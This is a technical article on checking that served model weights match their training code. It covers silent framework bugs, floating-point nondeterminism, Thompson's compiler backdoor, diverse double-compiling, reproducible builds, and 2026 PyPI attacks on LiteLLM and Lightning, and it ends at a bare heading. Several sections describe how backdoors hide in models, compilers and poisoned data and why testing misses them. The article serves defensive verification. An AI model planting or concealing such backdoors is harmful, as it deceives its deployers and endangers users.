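# Verifying the toolchain from training code to deployed model weights

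## What can change between training code and a served model

A large language model consists of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and software that uses those numbers to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its developers write code that defines how to train it. The toolchain connects that code to the answers a user reads. It includes compilers, software packages, training frameworks, file converters, the engine that runs the finished model, and the chips that the software runs on. Verifying the toolchain means checking that the model answering requests is the one that the training code and data define.

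Checking is needed because many toolchain faults are silent, meaning that they change results without crashing the program or reporting an error. In *Plumbline* (2026), Wen, Wang and colleagues at Amazon checked the training of five models on three frameworks and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. The loss, the prediction error that training is meant to reduce, often still fell as usual.

### One model, stage by stage

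Suppose a company downloads a model with public weights, trains it further on example conversations and builds a customer-service assistant on it.

The process starts from the source code for training and for the packages it calls. Compilers and installers turn this into a container image, a fixed set of programs that every machine in the cluster runs. The image may hold a different version of a library from the one the developers tested, or a package whose compiled form does not match its published source. An outdated library can change results without raising an error. Of the 61 problems at Amazon, 27 were caused by packages the framework depends on, not by the framework's own code.

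Data formatting converts text conversations into rows of integers, which hardly anyone reads. A chat template marks who is speaking, a tokenizer converts the result into numbers, and a loss mask selects the tokens from which the model learns. Wen and colleagues found that the mask for the model GLM-5.3-Flash left out the token that ends a reply, so training never taught the model to stop.

Distributed training uses many GPUs to turn those rows and the starting weights into new weights. Each GPU computes part of the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change each weight needs, and the framework adds the parts together. When the layers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash were split across eight GPUs, the framework summed one gradient a second time, so a small group of weights received eight times the correct gradient.

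During training, the framework saves checkpoints, which are files that hold the weights and usually the state of the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). A run resumed from a checkpoint should continue as if it had never stopped. In one GLM-5.3-Flash setup, the optimizer lost its step count when the run resumed. The resumed run's loss then differed from an uninterrupted run's by as much as 3.7%, while repeats of the uninterrupted run stayed within 0.02% of one another.

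The company also has to convert the checkpoint twice, once into the format its training framework uses and once into the format for serving. A loader for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, swapped the rows and columns of one matrix in each of 32 sub-networks. The matrices are square, so checking their dimensions did not reveal the error. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, which is worse than the loss of about 12 from guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 200,000 tokens. The loss still fell during training, and the run passed the checks for stable training.

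Quantization converts weights from 16 bits to eight or four, usually with a scale factor shared by each block of weights. This deliberately changes almost every weight. Some of the resulting changes in the model's answers can go unnoticed, because the average score can stay about the same while answers to a rare kind of question get worse.

A deep learning compiler then rewrites the model into faster kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a GPU or similar chip. It gains some of this speed by merging operations. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example in which a compiler replaced ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two expressions are mathematically equal, but their computed results can differ in the last digits.

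The inference engine loads the model weights, groups requests from many users into batches and computes logits, the scores for each possible next token. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an error in vLLM, a popular engine, that cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a common-sense test by nearly 30%. The engine still returned plausible answers and gave no warning. Its developers misdiagnosed the error for months before tracing it to the layers that limit how much earlier text each token can draw on.

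Sampling picks one token based on the logits. At temperature 0, the engine always picks the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. Higher temperatures add randomness. A model's release normally includes a file with the recommended sampling settings. Wen and colleagues found a converter that didn't write this file for three models, so an engine would use its default settings instead.

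The last stage is the product, which consists of the standing instructions that precede each conversation, the filters, and the software that routes requests to servers. Changing an instruction or misrouting a request alters the answers even when every upstream file is intact. Some Claude requests were misrouted in this way in August and September 2025.

### Why correct programs give different numbers

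Some differences between two runs of a model come from rounding, not from faults. Anyone who compares two programs has to know how large rounding differences can be.

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a fraction, like scientific notation in binary. The number of fraction bits determines how finely the format divides the interval between consecutive powers of two.

| Format | Exponent bits | Stored fraction bits | Step between 256 and 512 | Largest value |
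|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | about 0.00003 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 0.25 | 65,504 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 2 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

Language models mostly use bf16, which keeps the range of fp32 in half the space but is less precise. Its seven fraction bits give 128 steps between 256 and 512, so each step is 2 and the format can't represent 257.

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the grouping of a sum can change its result. For example, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. In the first sum, 256 + 1 is 257, exactly halfway between two available values, 256 and 258. The usual rule rounds a tie to the neighbour whose last bit is 0, here 256, and adding the second 1 gives 256 again. In the second sum, 1 + 1 is 2, and 256 + 2 is 258, which needs no rounding.

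Kernels usually keep the running total of a matrix product in fp32 and round at the end, which makes this sum exact. The same failure occurs in fp32 at 16,777,216, where the gap between representable numbers also reaches 2, and smaller rounding errors occur at every scale. *Numerical accuracy* (2021), a documentation page for the widely used framework PyTorch, states that some GPUs round intermediate totals to lower precision for speed, and that the bf16 setting which permits this is on by default.

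The wide gaps between bf16 values can cause serious errors. In one run that Wen and colleagues examined, the optimizer updated bf16 weights directly at a learning rate of 0.000005, which is roughly how far such an optimizer moves a weight in one step. The bf16 values nearest to a weight of 0.01 are about 0.00006 away, so the update rounds back to the old value. Of the sampled weights that a step should have changed, 92% did not change, yet the loss looked normal. *Scaling Context, Not Parameters* (Wu and Song, 2025) describes a model built for texts of half a million tokens that answered 741811 when asked to recall 7418118. The software was computing token positions in bf16, which can represent only multiples of 2,048 near position 300,000. Moving that calculation to fp32 fixed the error.

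Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) attributes changes in the order of a sum between requests to batch size. When few requests are waiting, a kernel may split each long sum among several processor cores and combine the parts; when many are waiting, each core can do whole sums. One user's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is. The lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. All had the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With kernels that fix the order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 were identical, but in a speed test on a smaller model the fastest version of these kernels took 42 seconds, compared with 26 seconds without them.

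Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much such differences affect a model's output. They ran models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in bf16 and did not vary in fp32. The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in bf16 was 1.04 points. Outputs diverge when two tokens have similar probabilities, because a small numerical difference can change which one ranks first. In one pair of runs, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first, and 46.64% and 46.65% in the second, so it chose a different token, which changed the context for everything after it.

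Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads, an explanation that Thinking Machines Lab rejects for the ordinary case. Later evidence favours the lab. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that on identical hardware the software and input shapes fix the order, except in certain kernels that unpack integer-quantized weights. A checker who reproduces the hardware, software and batches can therefore often demand exact equality instead of dismissing differences as noise. The checker can't demand this across GPU generations because, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), libraries select different kernels for different chips, and the chips' matrix units accumulate sums differently. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That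 Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) notes that splitting a model across a different number of GPUs can also change its outputs.

### What "faithful" can mean

Whether a served model is faithful to its reference depends on the standard of comparison, and four are in use.

Bitwise equality, the strictest standard, means that every bit of the two outputs or files is the same. It suits saving and copying, which should involve no arithmetic. For a computation, it requires the controlled conditions just described.

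The next standard allows a numerical difference up to a bound. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) call two networks ε-equivalent if ‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖ < ε for every input x in a given set. This is weaker because any change that keeps the difference below ε passes, whether it came from rounding or from a bug. ε has to be above the noise floor, which is the difference that rounding or repeated runs produce when nothing is wrong, but a large margin above that floor lets small faults pass.

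A third standard requires only the same decision on every input, meaning that both models give the same option the highest score. The scores themselves can differ by any amount as long as the top option stays the same. This standard isn't simply a weaker version of a numerical bound, because two models can meet the bound and still make different decisions. For example, a bound of 0.02 on each logit allows 10.00 and 9.99 to become 9.99 and 10.00, which flips the decision. The bound guarantees the same decision only on inputs where the top two logits are at least twice ε apart. Agreement on the top token is also not enough for a chat product that samples at a temperature above 0, because the probabilities of lower-ranked tokens affect what users read.

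Nobody can establish either of these last two properties for a large language model by trying every input, because ten tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000 already make about 10⁵³ prompts. The alternative is a proof, but Teuber and colleagues show that proving two networks make the same decision on every input is coNP-complete even for simple feed-forward networks, as was already known for ε-equivalence. In the worst case, the running time of every known method grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network.

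The weakest standard is that both versions of a model make the same decisions on the inputs somebody tested. Chen and colleagues compared three image classifiers with their compiled versions, using three compilers on a CPU and a GPU. The outputs differed numerically in all 18 combinations, always by less than a millionth, and the decisions matched on all 100 random test inputs. At 95% confidence, matching decisions on 100 random inputs rule out disagreement on more than about 3% of all inputs. Most toolchain tests are of this kind, and many are weaker still because they compare only benchmark scores. Two models can both score 80% while failing different questions.

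### Accidents, attacks and bad intentions

The value of a finite test depends on where the fault came from. If an accidental fault changes the decision on a fraction p of inputs, then n random tests miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the fault affects 1% of inputs, 100 tests miss it 37% of the time and 1,000 tests almost never do. The formula holds only if the test inputs resemble real use. A thousand short prompts would not have exposed the missing digit in Wu and Song's model, because it took a long text to trigger that fault.

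An attacker can make p lower than 1%. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts "Murphy's computer", which suffers random errors, with "Satan's computer", Anderson and Roger Needham's metaphor for the problem security engineers face. In a model, the typical attack is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The attacker picks a trigger that no tester will type by chance, and can also make the backdoor appear only after compilation, as Chen and colleagues did.

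More testing does not close this gap. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can alter a classifier so that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original. Inspecting the weights may not help either. For one restricted family of models, much simpler than a language model, the same paper proves that a backdoor can stay undetectable to someone who has the full weights and training data. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that whether a model has a backdoor depends on its output for every input, so a sound detector must give the same verdict on two models whose outputs always agree. A checker who fears an attack does better to rebuild the file independently and require the two files to be bitwise identical, which exposes any hidden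 change unless the attacker controls both builds.

Each of these comparisons requires a reference, but none of them shows whether the reference itself is sound. If the customer-service company trains on conversations that talk people out of refunds they are owed, a perfect toolchain will produce a model that does the same. If the weights it downloaded already contained a backdoor, a bitwise check of the conversion will pass and the backdoor will still be there.

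## Checking that the compiler matches its source code

A compiler translates the source code of a training framework or serving engine into a binary, the file of machine code that a processor runs. A tampered compiler can add instructions during the translation, and reading the framework's source will not reveal them. Reading the compiler's source will not reveal the tampering either if it exists only in the compiler's binary.

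### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described such a compiler in his 1983 Turing Award lecture. The printed version, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), builds the attack in three steps.

Thompson's "Reflections on Trusting Trust" starts with a program that prints its own source code. The program stores most of its text as data and uses that data twice, once to print the data and once to print the rest of the program. Otherwise, the instruction to print the text would have to contain the whole text, including itself. Thompson needed two properties of such programs: another program can write them, and they can carry any amount of extra code, which they copy along with everything else.

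Unix's C compiler is written in C, so an existing binary of the compiler has to compile each new version. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to accept `\v` as a name for the vertical tab, a character whose numeric code is 11. The natural source line would define `\v` as `\v`, but the existing binary rejects it. The programmer writes 11 instead, compiles the compiler, installs the result, and then changes the line to the natural form, which the new binary accepts. The line no longer contains the number 11, but every later binary will, because each one gets it from the binary that compiled it.

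The last step uses this inheritance for an attack. Thompson added two pieces of code to the compiler. One recognised the source of Unix's login program and made the compiled program accept a password Thompson knew, as well as the correct one. The other recognised the compiler's own source and used the self-reproducing technique to insert both pieces into the compiled compiler. Thompson compiled this version once, installed the binary and deleted both pieces from the source. Anyone who then compiled the clean compiler source with that binary got another backdoored compiler.

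*Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), a post on the blog research!rsc, describes a test of Thompson's backdoored compiler by Russ Cox, one of the developers of the programming language Go. Thompson had kept the code, but nobody asked to see it for 40 years, until Cox did. The attack, which Thompson had finished by June 1975, took 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. In an emulator of 1970s Unix, a clean compiler produced a 10,724-byte binary from the clean compiler source, while the backdoored compiler produced a 12,918-byte binary from the same source. Cox installed the backdoored compiler, rebuilt both the compiler and the login program from clean source, and could still log in to the administrator's account with the secret password.

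According to Cox, accounts of the original backdoored compiler differ in minor details but agree that it reached only one other group, PWB. That group noticed that the compiler grew each time it compiled itself. Thompson told Cox that a bug added one empty byte to a stored string in every generation. According to the online notes *Trusting Trust*, someone in the group then rebuilt the compiler from assembly code, a readable form of machine code, and unintentionally stopped the backdoor from reproducing itself. Thompson said in 2023 that the group never found out what had been wrong.

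Without the bug, the group would have had no such symptom to notice. Checking for that symptom is still a good test, because a compiler that repeatedly compiles its own unchanged source should eventually produce the same file every time. But a compiler with a correctly written backdoor also does this, as Cox's copy did, so passing the test doesn't show that a compiler is clean.

### Diverse double-compiling

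Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a user who runs untrusted code. David A. Wheeler found a defence that uses a second compiler. He published it in 2005 as diverse double-compiling and developed it further in his 2009 dissertation.

B is the suspect compiler binary, S is its published source, and T is an independent compiler for the same language. In the simplest case, the vendor built B by compiling S with an identical copy of B.

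1. Compile S with B. The output should be bitwise equal to B. If it isn't, B is not the product of S in the way the vendor described, or the build is not deterministic.
2. Compile S with T. Call the output Y.
3. Compile S with Y. Call the output Z.
4. Compare Z with B, bit by bit.

Y and B should behave identically, since both are translations of S. Comparing them directly would be useless, because two compilers choose different machine instructions for the same source. The second compilation gives both the same input, S, so they should produce the same output. In Cox's emulator, a clean chain would end in a 10,724-byte file, but the suspect binary is 12,918 bytes, so the comparison fails.

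Many vendors instead build each compiler with an earlier version. B may then differ from X, the compiler it produces from S, so the checker compares Z with X, which gives a weaker result. As Cox puts it, a match establishes that B inserts no backdoor when compiling itself. B could still insert one into the login program. The checker should therefore discard B after the match and use X, which matched Z.

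A match has this meaning only if T compiles S correctly, the compilation is deterministic, and nobody has tampered with the operating system that runs the test or the tool that compares the files. S therefore can't rely on quirks of B that T lacks. T need not be wholly trustworthy, because a backdoor in T would cause a mismatch unless it altered S in the same way as a backdoor in B. The two compilers are unlikely to share a backdoor if different people wrote them from scratch. T can also be slow and incomplete, provided it can compile S, so whoever runs the test could write a small compiler that is easy to audit.

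Even then, the match shows only that the binary corresponds to S. It doesn't detect a backdoor in S itself, so somebody still has to read the source.

A mismatch proves less than a match, because harmless causes are common. When Cox compared two generations of the backdoored compiler, six bytes differed because each binary contained the name of its source file, `ccevil.c` in one and `cc.c` in the other. Compiling once more from the same file name removed the difference. An investigator has to rule out such causes before a mismatch can count as evidence of an attack.

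### Reproducible builds

The same comparison works for software that doesn't compile itself. *Re-Py-ducible Builds* (Cascadian, 2025) gives the standard definition, under which a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bitwise identical copies of the specified files. Outsiders can then rebuild a vendor's program and compare the result with the copy the vendor distributes. If an attacker tampered with the vendor's build machine, the files will differ.

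Most builds fail this test at first, for mundane reasons. The slides *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (2026), from the Reproducible Builds project, list timestamps first and build paths second among the causes. Python, for instance, saves a compiled copy of each module together with the source file's modification date, so Cascadian got two different files from the same code 36 minutes apart. The usual fix is to set the environment variable SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which gives every build tool the same date. A build path is the directory where the compilation ran. According to a Debian bug report (2025), since closed, that path ended up in the list of places where the binary of PyTorch's audio library looks for other libraries.

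Operating systems don't guarantee the order in which they list a directory's contents, so the output of a tool that processes files as listed can vary between builds. Sorting the list fixes this. Parallelism causes a similar problem when several threads write results as they finish. Reproducible Builds (2024) describes a developer who got identical archives from Git, the version control program, only after restricting it to one thread. Details of the build environment can also leak into the output. The documentation of one Python program recorded the version of the build machine's operating system kernel, and parts of it were in Italian when the builder's language settings were Italian.

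Testers find these leaks by building a package twice under deliberately different conditions. *Variations introduced when testing Debian packages* lists these differences, which include default file permissions and a clock set 398 days ahead. When the results differ, the tool diffoscope unpacks both files layer by layer and shows where. This stress test is harsher than what a user needs. Paul Gevers (2026), of the release team at Debian, a large Linux distribution, contrasts it with a separate service that uses each package's recorded build environment to try to recreate the file Debian ships. A package can fail the stress test but pass this one, so the reader needs to know which test a vendor's reproducibility rate refers to.

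The rates vary widely between software collections.

| Collection | Comparison | Bitwise equal |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 14, in development | Two builds under varied conditions | 95.4% |
| Nix, packages from 2024 | Rebuilds of historical packages | Up to 93% |
| F-Droid, Android apps from 2018 to 2026 | New rebuilds of versions that had matched at publication | 78% |
| PyPI, popular releases | Rebuilds by two tools against the published files | 15.4% and 19.1% |

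The Debian figure counts the 36,485 packages that passed on the Reproducible Builds test pages; another 1,256 built but differed. In May 2026 Debian made reproducibility a condition of release. *Bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian's software now blocks from the next release any new packages that can't be reproduced and any updates that make existing packages less reproducible. Gevers added that maintainers may apply for exceptions.

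The Nix result comes from a ten-year study by Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, which Reproducible Builds (2026) summarised in its June report. Its July report, Reproducible Builds (2026), covers the F-Droid and PyPI studies. On F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had all matched once. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those matched, which gives the 78% in the table. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failed builds. A company that wants to verify its training software in five years should therefore store every input to the build now, including the compiler.

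Most machine learning projects install their Python packages from PyPI, the public index, so its low rate matters most here. Dietrich and colleagues studied 12,180 releases and wrote a tool that ignores differences it can show to be harmless. Counting only rebuilds from equivalent source, the tool established equivalence for 60.2% of one rebuilder's results and 78.9% of the other's. That makes many more packages checkable, but anyone using the tool must trust its rules for deciding which differences are harmless, whereas a bitwise comparison needs no such rules.

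### Bootstrapping from a small seed

Independent rebuilds expose a tampered build machine, but they can miss a tampered compiler. In a Debian demonstration described in a Reproducible Builds report, a computer installs a package only if independent rebuilders have signed a statement that they reproduced it. If they all use the same backdoored compiler, they will all produce the same backdoored file and sign the statement. In a paper covered by the same report, Muto and Suzaki argue that rebuilding cannot establish that the build used the intended tools. They propose recording which files a build reads as it runs, so that an outsider can check the tools without rebuilding.

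An alternative to diverse double-compiling is bootstrapping, which means building a compiler from something simpler. A bootstrap can be checked if it starts from something simple enough to inspect. The Go compiler is now written in Go, but its developers never required it to compile itself. Anyone can start with Go 1.4, whose compiler is written in C, use it to compile Go 1.5, use that to compile Go 1.6, and continue to the present version. Cox argues that such a chain leaves no place for a backdoor that exists only in a binary. The C compiler used to build Go 1.4 still has to be checked.

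GNU Guix, another Linux distribution, starts the chain much further back, with a seed program of a few hundred bytes that converts hexadecimal digits into machine code. With patience, a person can check the seed byte by byte. The seed builds a slightly more capable translator, which builds an assembler, and further steps lead to a minimal C compiler, then an old version of GCC, and then a current one. Every stage after the seed has source code. The chain still runs on an existing operating system kernel and processor, and Thompson warned in 1984 that tampering at the lowest levels, such as a processor's microcode, would be almost impossible to detect.

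How thorough the checks need to be depends on the attacker. Cox remarks that attackers don't need Thompson's backdoor, because there are far easier ways to attack a software supply chain, such as taking over a popular package. Simple rebuilding catches an attacker who alters a build server, and it takes a small fraction of the work of deeper checks. The deeper checks are meant to catch an attacker willing to compromise a compiler and wait.

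### Debian's PyTorch package

PyTorch is a hard test of these methods because it combines a large body of C++ with generated code and many outside libraries. Reproducible Builds' *pytorch* page records that Debian's package of version 2.6.0 built reproducibly on 64-bit PC processors on 15 March 2025.

The package's changelog, Debian (2026), lists two repairs to version 2.12 shortly after the new release rule took effect. On 30 May the maintainer removed a compiler option that put a random identifier into the debugging information on every compilation. The identifier made three libraries differ from build to build, including the one that does PyTorch's calculations on the CPU. The option's only benefit had been to save memory during the build. On 1 June the maintainer sorted a list of shader files (small programs for graphics chips) whose order had varied.

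It is unclear whether Debian's current *pytorch* package is reproducible. Version 2.12.1 entered Debian's testing branch on 14 July 2026, while the blocking rule was in force, which suggests that it had passed or had an exception. Five days later the package's tracking page began to show the warning "Fails to build during reproducibility testing", which was still there on 22 September. The warning's standard text covers different output, a failed build or some other problem in the test environment, so the warning is not evidence that two successful builds differed.

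A confirmed result would also cover only what Debian, on the page for *libtorch-test*, calls the CPU-only version of PyTorch. Large models train on GPUs, and the code for those is in separate variants, one for NVIDIA's CUDA software and one for AMD's ROCm. According to a developer's note of 2 August on the *pytorch* page, the CUDA build still lacked some dependencies. The AMD variant had built by July, but without two fast implementations of attention (the operation that relates the tokens of a text to one another), because Debian doesn't have the library they need.

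Many companies install PyTorch from its developers' own files instead of Debian's. Those files come from a different build, so rebuilding Debian's package gives no direct evidence about them. The versions can also differ, as in September, when the developers were already offering 2.14.0.

### Closed GPU compilers and libraries

Diverse double-compiling begins by compiling the suspect compiler's source code with another compiler, so it can't be used when that source is unavailable. NVIDIA does not publish the source of the program that turns its intermediate GPU code into machine instructions, or of its main libraries for matrix multiplication and neural network operations.

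Reproducible builds remain possible in a limited sense. Two parties can confirm that they hold identical copies of the closed compiler, use it to compile the same open code and compare the outputs. A match rules out tampering on either party's build machine, but it can't reveal a backdoor in the compiler, which would alter both outputs in the same way.

Some compilation happens after the package is finished. According to the changelog, Debian built its CUDA variant in 2025 for a list of GPU generations ending in "9.0+PTX". PTX is NVIDIA's intermediate code, and including it lets the driver on a user's computer compile the program for GPUs newer than those on the list. PyTorch's own compiler can also generate new kernels while a model runs. The final machine instructions are then not in any package that anyone could rebuild, so the checker would have to capture them on the machine that runs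 the model.

AMD publishes the source of its GPU compiler, so the approach can cover more of AMD's toolchain than NVIDIA's, though not the firmware or the chip. For NVIDIA's closed parts, a checker can compare each kernel's results with those of a reference implementation. This finds accidental errors but, like all finite testing, is weak against a deliberate backdoor. The threat extends to deep learning compilers. In the ImpNet attack, the compiler inserts a backdoor into the model it compiles.

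### Are trained weights like a compiled binary?

Training resembles compilation in some ways. It takes in code, data and settings and produces a large file that nobody can read. Describing how the compiler inherits its knowledge of `\v`, Thompson wrote that the programmer must "train" the compiler and that the result was as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

Models can inherit hidden behavior much as compilers do. The customer-service company that downloads a model and trains it further is building from a binary. If the downloaded weights contain a backdoor, it won't appear in the company's data or code, just as the number 11 didn't appear in the compiler's source. A model trained on text that another model wrote can inherit traits in a similar way. The equivalent of Guix's seed would be random weights and data of known origin, but training from that starting point costs far more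 than most companies can afford.

As with compilation, a developer can also record the exact code, data, starting weights and settings used to train a model, and someone else can in principle repeat the run and compare the weights. But repeating a compilation takes minutes or hours on ordinary machines, while retraining a large model can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks. Someone who wants to reproduce the weights bit for bit also can't simply use different hardware, as people rebuilding ordinary software often can.

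Diverse double-compiling has no counterpart in training. It works because a programming language gives source code a fixed meaning, so two correct compilers can turn a compiler's source into different machine code that behaves the same. When the two resulting compilers each compile that source again, they produce identical files. Two correct training frameworks round their sums differently, and the differences feed into every later step, so the final weights differ in behaviour as well as in their bits. A second stage can't remove these differences, because a language model doesn't take its own training code as input and produce its own weights. A checker can still train on two frameworks and require the results to agree within a tolerance, but an attacker can hide a change inside that tolerance.

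Differences between two sets of weights are also harder to interpret than differences between two builds of a program. Diffoscope can often trace a difference between builds to a date or a directory name, and the checker can decide that it is harmless. If two sets of weights differ in billions of small numbers, no tool can identify which differences come from rounding and which might be a backdoor.

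Source code also specifies what a program should do, so an expert who has read a compiler's source and matched it to the binary knows a good deal about how the compiler will behave. Training data contain no such specification, so someone could read every document in a training set, reproduce the exact weights and still not know how the model will answer a new question. A few poisoned examples among billions can look ordinary to a reader and still teach the model to respond to a trigger. Reproducing the weights would establish where they came from, which helps to rule out later tampering, but the model's behaviour would still need to be tested separately.

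## Controlling dependencies and signing the artifacts

Rebuilding a package shows whether its binary matches its source, but a company that trains or serves a model may install hundreds of packages and can't rebuild them all. It also moves its own files from the training cluster to storage, then to a converter and the servers, and anyone with write access to any of these can swap a file. The usual defence is a five-step procedure.

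1. Pin every package by its hash, so that the installer accepts only the exact file someone chose earlier.
2. Build in an isolated environment that holds those files and no credentials the build doesn't need.
3. Record the provenance of each output, meaning the inputs, tools and steps that produced it.
4. Sign the output and its provenance.
5. Verify all of this at each handover, before any program opens the file.

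### Pinning packages by hash

The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A hash therefore identifies a file's contents more reliably than a version number, which is only a label.

A version tag can be moved to point to different code. On 19 March 2026 attackers took over a service account belonging to Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes how the attackers published a malicious release and redirected 75 of the 76 version tags of the add-on that runs Trivy in automated builds to malicious code. Projects that referred to one of those tags got the attackers' code, while a project that referred to the hash of an earlier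 Git commit would have kept the old code.

For Python packages, the hashes go in a lock file, which lists everything to install, including the packages that other packages need. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that the common command `pip freeze` doesn't produce a real lock file, because it records only names and versions.

A matching hash doesn't show that the file was safe when somebody chose it. *lightning PyPI Compromise* (2026), an analysis by the security company Snyk of an attack described below, took the hash of one malicious release from a public lock file whose owner had pinned that release. PyPI therefore also recommends a cooldown, which makes the installer ignore any release younger than, say, three days. This gives other people time to find malware, but it also delays security fixes, so some update tools skip the cooldown for those.

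### LiteLLM, 24 March

LiteLLM is a library and gateway that passes an application's requests to models from many providers. Its build process ran the Trivy scanner without pinning the version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) names two other causes of the compromise: every build step shared one environment, and the passwords for publishing releases were stored there permanently, so the compromised scanner could read them. The attackers then uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 straight to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release process.

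LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists what the malware collected, including cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so even an unrelated script could trigger the theft. According to Trend Micro (2026), people noticed only because a bug made the malware start copies of itself until machines crashed.

Reports differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, while PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when it blocked installation. PyPI's figure is better because PyPI carried out the quarantine and received the first report of malware 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. A 40-minute exposure would mean that PyPI blocked the package before anyone had reported it. Counting from 10:39, the quarantine came at about 13:11. LiteLLM more cautiously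 advises checking any installation made before 16:00, when the versions were deleted.

Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimated from LiteLLM's normal traffic of 15 to 20 million installs a week that 40–50% of installs were fetching the latest version instead of a pinned one. Some of those users got LiteLLM only because another package depended on it. LiteLLM's own container image was not affected because it pinned its dependencies.

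### PyTorch Lightning, 30 April

PyTorch Lightning is a framework that organises training code written in PyTorch. Two compromised versions, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, kept the real library working but added a program that started in the background when a script imported the library. The program stole credentials and could use them to commit files to the victim's repositories. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook counts this compromise as the third prominent attack on AI packages in PyPI within six weeks.

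Snyk found that the project kept a long-lived PyPI upload token among its build secrets. The public repository had no tag, release or build run for 2.6.3. It had a tag for 2.6.2, but the publishing step had failed in March, and users had been asking where that version was. Snyk infers that the attackers stole the token and uploaded both files directly. Lightning AI, which develops the framework, hasn't confirmed this. Its advisory, as reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) as of 12 May, describes the cause as still under investigation.

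The advisory doesn't give an exposure time either, so the length of this attack can only be bounded. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* puts the second upload 13 minutes after the first. An automated scanner flagged the releases within about 18 minutes, and Snyk notes that the package could still be installed at that point. PyPI had quarantined it by the time Snyk published its analysis that day. A more exact figure would require PyPI's upload and quarantine times.

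PyPI carries the framework under two names, `lightning` and the older `pytorch-lightning`. OSV files the advisory under `pytorch-lightning`, but Snyk found that only `lightning` was affected. Anyone searching old lock files should look for both.

In both attacks, the project's issue tracker was a poor source of warnings. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that the LiteLLM owner's account closed the public report while hundreds of bots flooded it with comments. At Lightning, users filed four reports in an hour, and an automated project account closed each one within 15 minutes.

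### LiteLLM again, 21 October

After March, LiteLLM separated the stages of its build, stopped using a stored PyPI token and began signing its container images. In October, attackers got malware through all of these controls.

A signer uses a private key to compute a short value, called a digital signature, from a file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the file. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly those bytes. It doesn't show who signed them or whether they are safe.

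*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key that LiteLLM exposed in a public repository on 27 May. Staff removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October the attackers used it to enter an internal tool, where they found a GitHub token with full control over the company's repositories, and from there they obtained two engineers' tokens. They changed the release process to fetch its package from their own repository, then used one engineer's token to start the release and the other's to approve it. Approval normally required an account locked to a device in the office, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule earlier that week to publish faster. Jensen and Wang add that the attackers could have switched the rule off anyway.

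LiteLLM said its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0. PyPI offered it from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC, and the container images stayed up until 14:20. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's estimate of 49,000 downloads.

Sigstore, an open-source signing project whose tool LiteLLM uses, also supports signing without a stored key. The signer proves an identity, such as an email address or a particular build workflow, and receives a certificate that expires within minutes. A transparency log, which is a public list to which entries can only be added, then records the signature. The log arranges its entries in a tree in which each node is the hash of the two nodes below it, so altering an old entry changes the hash at the top. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of a billion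 entries takes about 30 hashes, one per level.

A project can watch the log for signatures it didn't make. In November, LiteLLM switched to this method, which leaves no signing key to steal. The method alone would not have stopped the October attack, because the attackers controlled the workflow whose identity the certificate would have confirmed.

### Which controls would have worked

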